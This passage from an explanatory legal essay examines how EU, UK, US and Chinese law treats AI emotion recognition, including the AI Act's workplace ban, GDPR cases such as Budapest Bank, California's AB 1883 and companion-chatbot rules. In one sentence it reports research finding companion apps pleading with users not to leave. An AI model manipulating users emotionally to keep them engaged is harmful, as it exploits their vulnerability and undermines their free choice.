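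If these are the reasons, the ban looks too narrow, because a scowl is no better evidence of anger in a shop than in an office. The Act's justification is that employees and students are in a weak position and can't easily refuse what an employer or school demands. That explains why the ban leaves out dating apps, which people can delete, but not why it leaves out the police and border guards. A traveller has far less power over a border guard than most employees have over their bosses, yet the Act lists AI lie detectors for law enforcement and border control as high-risk instead of banning them. A successor to iBorderCtrl, the virtual policeman that questioned travellers, could therefore be legal if other laws allowed it.

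The safety exception is also hard to justify scientifically. If emotion recognition is too unreliable to judge whether a cashier is bored, it is hard to see why an employer should trust it where lives are at stake. A defender could point out that a false alarm does little harm compared with an accident, but missed warnings could kill people if managers relied on the system and dropped other precautions.

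Someone who thinks the ban is too broad can start from the same recital, because the science can improve but the ban has no exception for systems that pass a good test. It would forbid an employer from offering an accurate burnout detector to staff who wanted one, even though some people might get help sooner. The strongest reply is based on privacy and power, and it would justify the ban even if the technology worked perfectly. An employee may find it hard to refuse an "optional" detector, and an accurate reading of her distress exposes more than a false one would.

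The ban applies only to inferring emotions, so the Commission allows a broadcaster to count how often its news presenters smile at the camera. By the same reasoning, a supermarket could film its cashiers all day and count their smiles without breaking this ban, though the cashiers would probably feel as closely watched as if the software had labelled them "happy". EU countries may pass laws that protect workers better, so a national parliament could close this gap.

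### Penalties and enforcement

A company that breaks one of the bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Failing to inform people about emotion recognition can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3%. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower figure. A start-up with a turnover of €1 million could therefore be fined at most €30,000 for not telling its users about emotion recognition, which might not deter a company that expected to grow quickly.

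The Future of Privacy Forum describes supervision as highly fragmented. National authorities handle most cases, but the Commission's AI Office is solely responsible for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI embedded in the largest online platforms and search engines. If Google offered a voice companion built on Gemini, the AI Office would normally supervise it, whereas an independent dating company that used Gemini would answer to a national authority. The AI Office can inspect premises, demand explanations of a system and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover.

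The Commission's guidelines rely on hypothetical examples, so they give little idea of how regulators will treat a real product. Hungary fined Budapest Bank over its analysis of callers' emotions, but it did so under data protection law, before the AI Act.

Anyone with grounds to think a company has broken the Act can complain to the authorities, and Daniel wouldn't need to prove that he suffered a loss. He would first have to find out that someone had analysed him, which is difficult if the company broke the rule requiring it to tell him.

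## Data protection law and rules outside the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, helps Daniel more than the AI Act does. The GDPR has applied since May 2018 to nearly every organisation that handles information about identifiable people in the EU. A score such as "interested, 72%", stored beside Daniel's name, is information about him even if it is wrong. In a 2017 case about exam papers, the EU's Court of Justice held that opinions and assessments of a person can be personal data.

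Whoever decides why and how to use the data is the controller and needs one of six legal bases for using it. The realistic options for companies that read cues are consent and legitimate interests. A dating company might also argue that it must score video calls to fulfil its contract with Daniel, but people can hold a video date without a score.

To rely on legitimate interests, the company has to pass a three-part test:

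1. It has a lawful interest, such as improving its matches.
2. It needs to process the data to pursue that interest.
3. Daniel's rights and interests don't outweigh it.

Scoring the calls would probably fail the second part, because the company could instead ask Daniel afterwards whether he wants to see Ruth again, which is less intrusive and almost certainly more accurate. The remaining option is consent, which the GDPR also requires to be informed, specific, free and revocable.

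### The Budapest Bank case

Hungary's privacy regulator, NAIH, fined a bank that had relied on legitimate interests to analyse its callers' emotions. The EDPB's *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a summary supplied by NAIH, identifies the bank as Budapest Bank. NAIH came across the software during another case and opened its own investigation in 2021. Lewis Silkin's *Budapest Bank stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* dates the practice under investigation from May 2018 to September 2021.

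The bank recorded every customer service call. Each night, software searched the new recordings for keywords from a fixed list and estimated each caller's emotional state. It then ranked the callers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry, and senior employees used the ranking to decide whom to call back. The software kept the results with the recording for 45 days. According to NAIH's *Annual Report 2021*, the bank also used the analysis to assess the work of its customer service staff.

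Callers had no way of knowing this. The bank's privacy statement mentioned quality control and complaint prevention but not voice analysis. They also couldn't object. The bank admitted that it had known about both failings for years and had decided it couldn't fix them, although its documents said it fully respected callers' rights.

The bank claimed two interests, keeping its customers and making its internal operations more efficient, and NAIH found that it had failed to distinguish them. The bank's impact assessment (a study of risks that the GDPR requires for high-risk processing) correctly classed the analysis as high-risk but offered no real remedy. In its assessment of legitimate interests, the bank established only that the analysis served its own interests and did not weigh the negative effects on callers.

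Lawyers interpret the decision differently. CMS's *GDPR Enforcement in Hungary* (2026) stresses that NAIH did not consider the use of AI unlawful in itself, and attributes the outcome to the bank's inadequate assessments. On that reading, a company with better assessments might win. Technology's Legal Edge, a blog by lawyers at DLA Piper, highlights NAIH's view that only free and informed consent could justify analysing emotions in voices. On that reading, the bank would have lost however good its assessments were. The annual report supports the stricter reading, stating that the legal basis "could only be consent". NAIH's view does not bind regulators or courts in other countries.

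In February 2022 NAIH ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions. If the bank continued the rest of the voice analysis, it had to inform callers properly and let them object. For employees, the bank had to limit the analysis to what was necessary and tell them what consequences it could have. NAIH also fined the bank 250 million forints (about €650,000). In May 2026 this was still the largest GDPR fine in Hungary, according to CMS.

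The GDPR still protects the bank's customers more strongly than the AI Act, which would require the bank to inform them but not to ask for their consent. Even asking may not be enough, because a caller whose card has just stopped working can't freely consent unless the bank will help them just as quickly if they say no.

### When a face counts as biometric data

Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, including health data and biometric data. A controller that handles such data needs both an ordinary legal basis and an exception from a short list. The exceptions include explicit consent but not a company's legitimate interests.

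The GDPR defines biometric data more narrowly than the AI Act does, so a video of Daniel's face doesn't automatically count as biometric data. Article 9 covers biometric data only when the purpose is to identify him. It applies if a dating app compares his face with his profile photograph to verify his identity. It probably doesn't apply if the app measures the corners of his mouth to estimate whether he is amused, although the company may learn more about him this way. The estimate is still personal data, so the company needs a legal basis for processing it.

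Better emotion recognition could bring more systems under Article 9. A program that learned over months what a particular person's scowl usually means would need to identify that person each time. If it did so by face or voice rather than by account, it would be using biometric data to identify them. Separately, the output of software that claims to detect depression is likely to count as health data.

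### Whether inferred attraction is sensitive data

Article 9 also covers data about a person's sex life or sexual orientation. A ruling about Lithuanian anti-corruption rules suggests that this includes attraction scores, even though they don't state a person's orientation.

Lithuania required the heads of bodies that receive public money to declare their private interests, and published most of each declaration online, including the name of the person's spouse or partner. Readers could often deduce the official's sexual orientation from that name, even though a name isn't sensitive in itself. In *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), the Court of Justice of the EU had to decide whether data that reveal sexual orientation only through such a deduction belong to the special categories of personal data.

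The Court concluded that data which can indirectly disclose someone's sexual orientation are special-category data under Article 9 of the GDPR. The article's wording gave some support to a narrower reading, because it covers data "revealing" a person's political opinions but data "concerning" their sex life or sexual orientation, and "concerning" suggests a more direct link. The Court rejected this distinction, partly because the GDPR defines data "concerning health" as data that "reveal" something about health. It also reasoned that a narrow reading would defeat the purpose of the extra protection.

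For an attraction detector, the argument would run like this:

1. Data from which someone can deduce a person's sexual orientation fall under Article 9.
2. A record that Daniel is attracted to Ruth allows a reader to deduce that he is attracted to women.
3. So the record falls under Article 9.

A company probably could not defend itself by arguing that its scores, unlike a spouse's name, are barely better than guesses about orientation. The argument would be awkward for a company that sells the scores, and in a 2023 case involving Meta, the Court said that the prohibition in Article 9 applies whether or not the information revealed is correct.

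The company would do better to dispute the second step. "Wants to meet again" can express friendship, and the women in the accelerometer study tended to want another meeting with men they rated highly as friends. A score that measured only this wish might reveal nothing about orientation. But a company that advertises romantic chemistry would struggle to make this argument to a regulator.

Critics reasonably argue that the ruling is too broad. If every possible deduction counts, a restaurant booking for two on Valentine's Day could be special-category data. Courts may eventually exclude deductions that nobody intends to make, but that wouldn't help the maker of an attraction detector, because the product is designed to deduce attraction.

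Article 9 has an exception for data that a person has clearly made public, but it doesn't let a company freely use other data about that person. Chrysostomides Advocates & Legal Consultants' *Data protection judgment in Case C-446/21 Maximilian Schrems v Meta Platforms Ireland* describes a 2024 ruling that a social network can't use all the personal data it obtains for targeted advertising without limits on time or type of data. The claimant, Max Schrems, had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public event, and the Court held that this didn't entitle Facebook to process other data about his orientation. By analogy, if Daniel's dating profile states that he is looking for women, that doesn't permit the company to work out from his blushes which women he likes.

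Newman (2025), in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*, reports that in 2025 the European Commission removed an amendment on special categories of data (sensitive data) from its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* (2026) reports that the package's other GDPR amendments were moving more slowly than its changes to the AI Act and had not been agreed by mid-2026. The campaign group EDRi, in *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), welcomed the first compromise between governments but still wanted lawmakers to reject the whole package.

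### Where the household exemption stops

The GDPR doesn't apply to what an individual does in a "purely personal or household activity". If Ruth analyses a video call at home and tells nobody the result, she is very likely exempt. Daniel would then have no GDPR claim against her, however sensitive the reading.

Two rulings limit the exemption. In 2003 the Court of Justice decided that a Swedish church volunteer wasn't exempt when she wrote about her colleagues on a web page that anyone could read. In 2014 it decided the same about a Czech man whose security camera filmed the public footpath outside his home. So Ruth would lose the exemption if she posted Daniel's scores publicly online.

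It is harder to say whether she would lose the exemption just by wearing the glasses in a bar. The Czech ruling suggests that she might, because her camera points away from her private life and towards other people in a place open to the public. But the Czech camera was fixed and recorded continuously, while Ruth is looking at her own date. A tourist who photographs a friend in a crowded square also captures strangers, and few people think the tourist needs a legal basis. Ruth therefore has a better case for exemption if the glasses analyse only Daniel than if they score everyone at the bar.

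If Ruth isn't exempt, she is a controller. She would have to inform Daniel and, if the glasses estimate attraction, would in practice need his explicit consent. German consumer organisations have complained that Ray-Ban doesn't warn buyers about privacy law, which matters because Ruth may not know she has these duties.

The exemption covers Ruth but not the company that makes the glasses. According to the GDPR's explanatory notes, the law still applies to those who provide the means for private individuals to process data. If footage of Daniel's face goes to the company's servers, the company must comply, and if it keeps the footage to train its models, it is a controller in its own right. If the glasses process everything on the device and send nothing back, the company may have no such duties. That design keeps Daniel's data from the company, but it leaves him with nobody to complain to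 about Ruth's use of the glasses.

### California's ban on reading workers' emotions

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, so protection depends on the state and the setting. In 2026, California passed AB 1883, a law on emotion recognition at work. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists it among the laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September, although a trade report in early October described it as unsigned.

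The text of California's *AB 1883* (CalMatters, 2026) forbids employers from using AI surveillance tools on employees to recognise, infer or predict emotional states, or to collect neural data, meaning measurements of activity in the nervous system. It also covers public employers, including cities and the University of California.

California's AB 1883 goes further in one respect than the EU's workplace ban, which applies only to biometric data. AB 1883 defines a surveillance tool as any system that collects employees' data, communications or behaviour, among other things, by means other than a person's direct observation. An employer that used a language model to identify resentful staff from their emails would therefore seem to break the Californian law but not the EU ban.

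The law is narrower in other respects. It defines an employee as a person employed by an employer, so it probably doesn't protect job applicants, whom the EU ban does cover. A recruiter in Los Angeles could still score candidates' enthusiasm on video, unless another law prevented it. The law also refers only to emotional states, while the AI Act also mentions intentions, so an employer could argue that predicting resignations is still allowed.

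AB 1883 has two exemptions. The first lets employers use surveillance tools "to ensure safety", which the law doesn't define. A trucking company could argue that detecting drivers' anger prevents accidents. Unlike an EU employer, it wouldn't have to show that no less intrusive method would work. The second exemption covers the development of aircraft and of national security, military, space or defence products, but only where an employer reasonably needs the tool to comply with a federal law, regulation or binding contract.

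The penalty is up to $500 per violation. The law doesn't specify whether analysing one employee for a year is one violation or hundreds. If each employee counted once, a company that analysed 1,000 workers would face at most $500,000 in these penalties. A court can also order the company to stop and award punitive damages. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law. Earlier drafts explicitly allowed employees to sue, but lawmakers removed that provision, along with broader limits on facial recognition and on inferring workers' religion or disability.

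AB 1883 doesn't set its own start date. Californian laws generally take effect on 1 January of the following year, which in this case means 1 January 2027, according to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*, a briefing by the law firm Wiley.

### Biometric and recording laws in the United States

Under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, a company must inform people in writing and get a written release before it collects a voiceprint or a scan of their face geometry, whatever it wants the data for. People can sue for $1,000 if a violation was negligent and $5,000 if it was intentional or reckless. Since a 2024 amendment, repeated scans of the same person by the same method count as one violation. The risk of these lawsuits gives companies far more reason to take care than a $500 penalty that only officials can pursue.

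An Illinois dating app that mapped Daniel's face to score his smile could therefore be sued even if the score was accurate and nobody used it. But the Act has a gap like the GDPR's. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court decided that the Act doesn't cover face data that can't identify anyone. A developer could argue that this excludes a list of action units, because the list is no more identifying than the word "smiling".

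Illinois's Act has no household exemption, and it applies to individuals as well as companies. If Ruth's glasses scanned Daniel's face geometry in Chicago, he could try to sue her, but he would have to persuade a court that Ruth, rather than the company, had collected the scan.

Laws on recording conversations are older and apply more clearly to private individuals. US federal law lets someone record a conversation if one participant agrees, and Ruth is a participant. California and several other states require everyone's agreement when a conversation is confidential. A quiet talk at home would normally count as confidential, but a loud exchange at a crowded bar might not.

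These laws cover speech, so a camera that reads Daniel's face without capturing sound doesn't break them. An earbud app that analyses his voice and immediately discards the sound is a borderline case, because its maker can argue that it never recorded anything. Once Daniel has agreed to a recording, these laws give him little say over what software Ruth runs on it later.

### Claims about accuracy

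The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects US consumers, can act against deceptive advertising without any law specific to AI. In 2025 it took action against Workado, a company that advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found the detector 53% accurate on general text. The FTC's order required Workado to have reliable evidence for such claims.

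The same reasoning would apply to a company that advertised glasses as "90% accurate at detecting attraction". The company would need to test the glasses on people like its customers, using the daters' own reports as the ground truth. The FTC would have much less to test in an advertisement that promised only "conversation tips".

The UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has also made scientific evidence central. In October 2022 it warned organisations about emotion analysis technologies, saying it had yet to see one develop in a way that satisfied data protection law. The warning did not ban them, but British law is still close to the GDPR, so a company that ignored the warning would have trouble showing that its analysis was fair and accurate. British law also has a household exemption, so Ruth's position is much the same as in the EU.

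### Companion chatbots in the United States and China

Laws on companion chatbots concern a user's relationship with a program, whether or not it reads faces or voices. New York's law, which has applied since November 2025, requires companions to remind users that they aren't talking to a human and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. California's governor signed a similar law in October 2025, as part of a package described in *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California’s leadership in protecting children* (Governor of California, 2025). The California law adds protections for children, including regular reminders to take a break.

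These laws would prohibit an AI companion from ignoring a suicidal message or letting users believe it was human, but not from begging a healthy adult not to say goodbye, which De Freitas and colleagues found happening on several popular apps.

China has proposed to regulate that directly. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and interact with users emotionally. Under the draft, a companion service must stop promptly when a user asks to leave, and must not obstruct them. It must also show a reminder after two hours of continuous use. (These details come from the draft, and later versions may differ.)

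The draft would also require companies to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service, and to step in when they detect extreme distress or addiction. This is close to the opposite of the approach in AB 1883, because it would oblige companies to infer feelings. The requirement has a good reason behind it, since a companion must recognise despair to respond to it. But the company would then hold an estimate of when each user is most vulnerable, and would have to keep it from the staff who try to increase use. The benefit also depends on accuracy, because a system that relied on tone of voice might not help a user who sounds cheerful while planning suicide.

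### Sensor, inference, use or claim

Lawmakers can regulate the sensor that captures a cue, the inference that software draws from it, the use of the result, or the seller's claims about the product. Most of the laws above regulate more than one of these, but each approach leaves a different gap when Ruth meets Daniel for a drink.

A rule about sensors is the easiest for Daniel to use, because he may be able to see a camera or a recording light, and he doesn't have to prove what the software did with the pictures. But the rule wouldn't cover analysis of his text messages or of a video he let Ruth take. It would also burden a blind woman whose glasses only tell her that he is smiling.

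AB 1883 and the EU's workplace ban target inferences, so a company can't avoid them by switching cameras. Inspectors can ask for contracts, settings and logs at a workplace, but on a date the only evidence may be a word that appeared on Ruth's lens for two seconds.

Rules about use permit harmless readings and restrict harmful uses of them, such as pressuring someone to stay or spend money. They would not protect Daniel if Ruth saw the reading "nervous", kept it to herself and went home early. People are free to end a date for any reason, including a bad one, and a law against this would intrude on Ruth's life more than the glasses intrude on Daniel's.

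Advertising claims are the easiest to police because they are public and regulators can demand the tests behind them. A ban on unsupported percentages would prevent some of the harm from false readings, but it would protect the buyer more than the person being read. If a company built glasses that could detect attraction and advertised them honestly, a rule about claims would not protect Daniel at all.

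For private dates, the most practical rules are therefore those that apply to the product before Ruth buys it. Regulators can require a signal that bystanders notice and understand, and evidence for any score the product displays, without investigating individual dates. Neither requirement would make Ruth ask Daniel for permission, and a determined user could still run a recording through other software.
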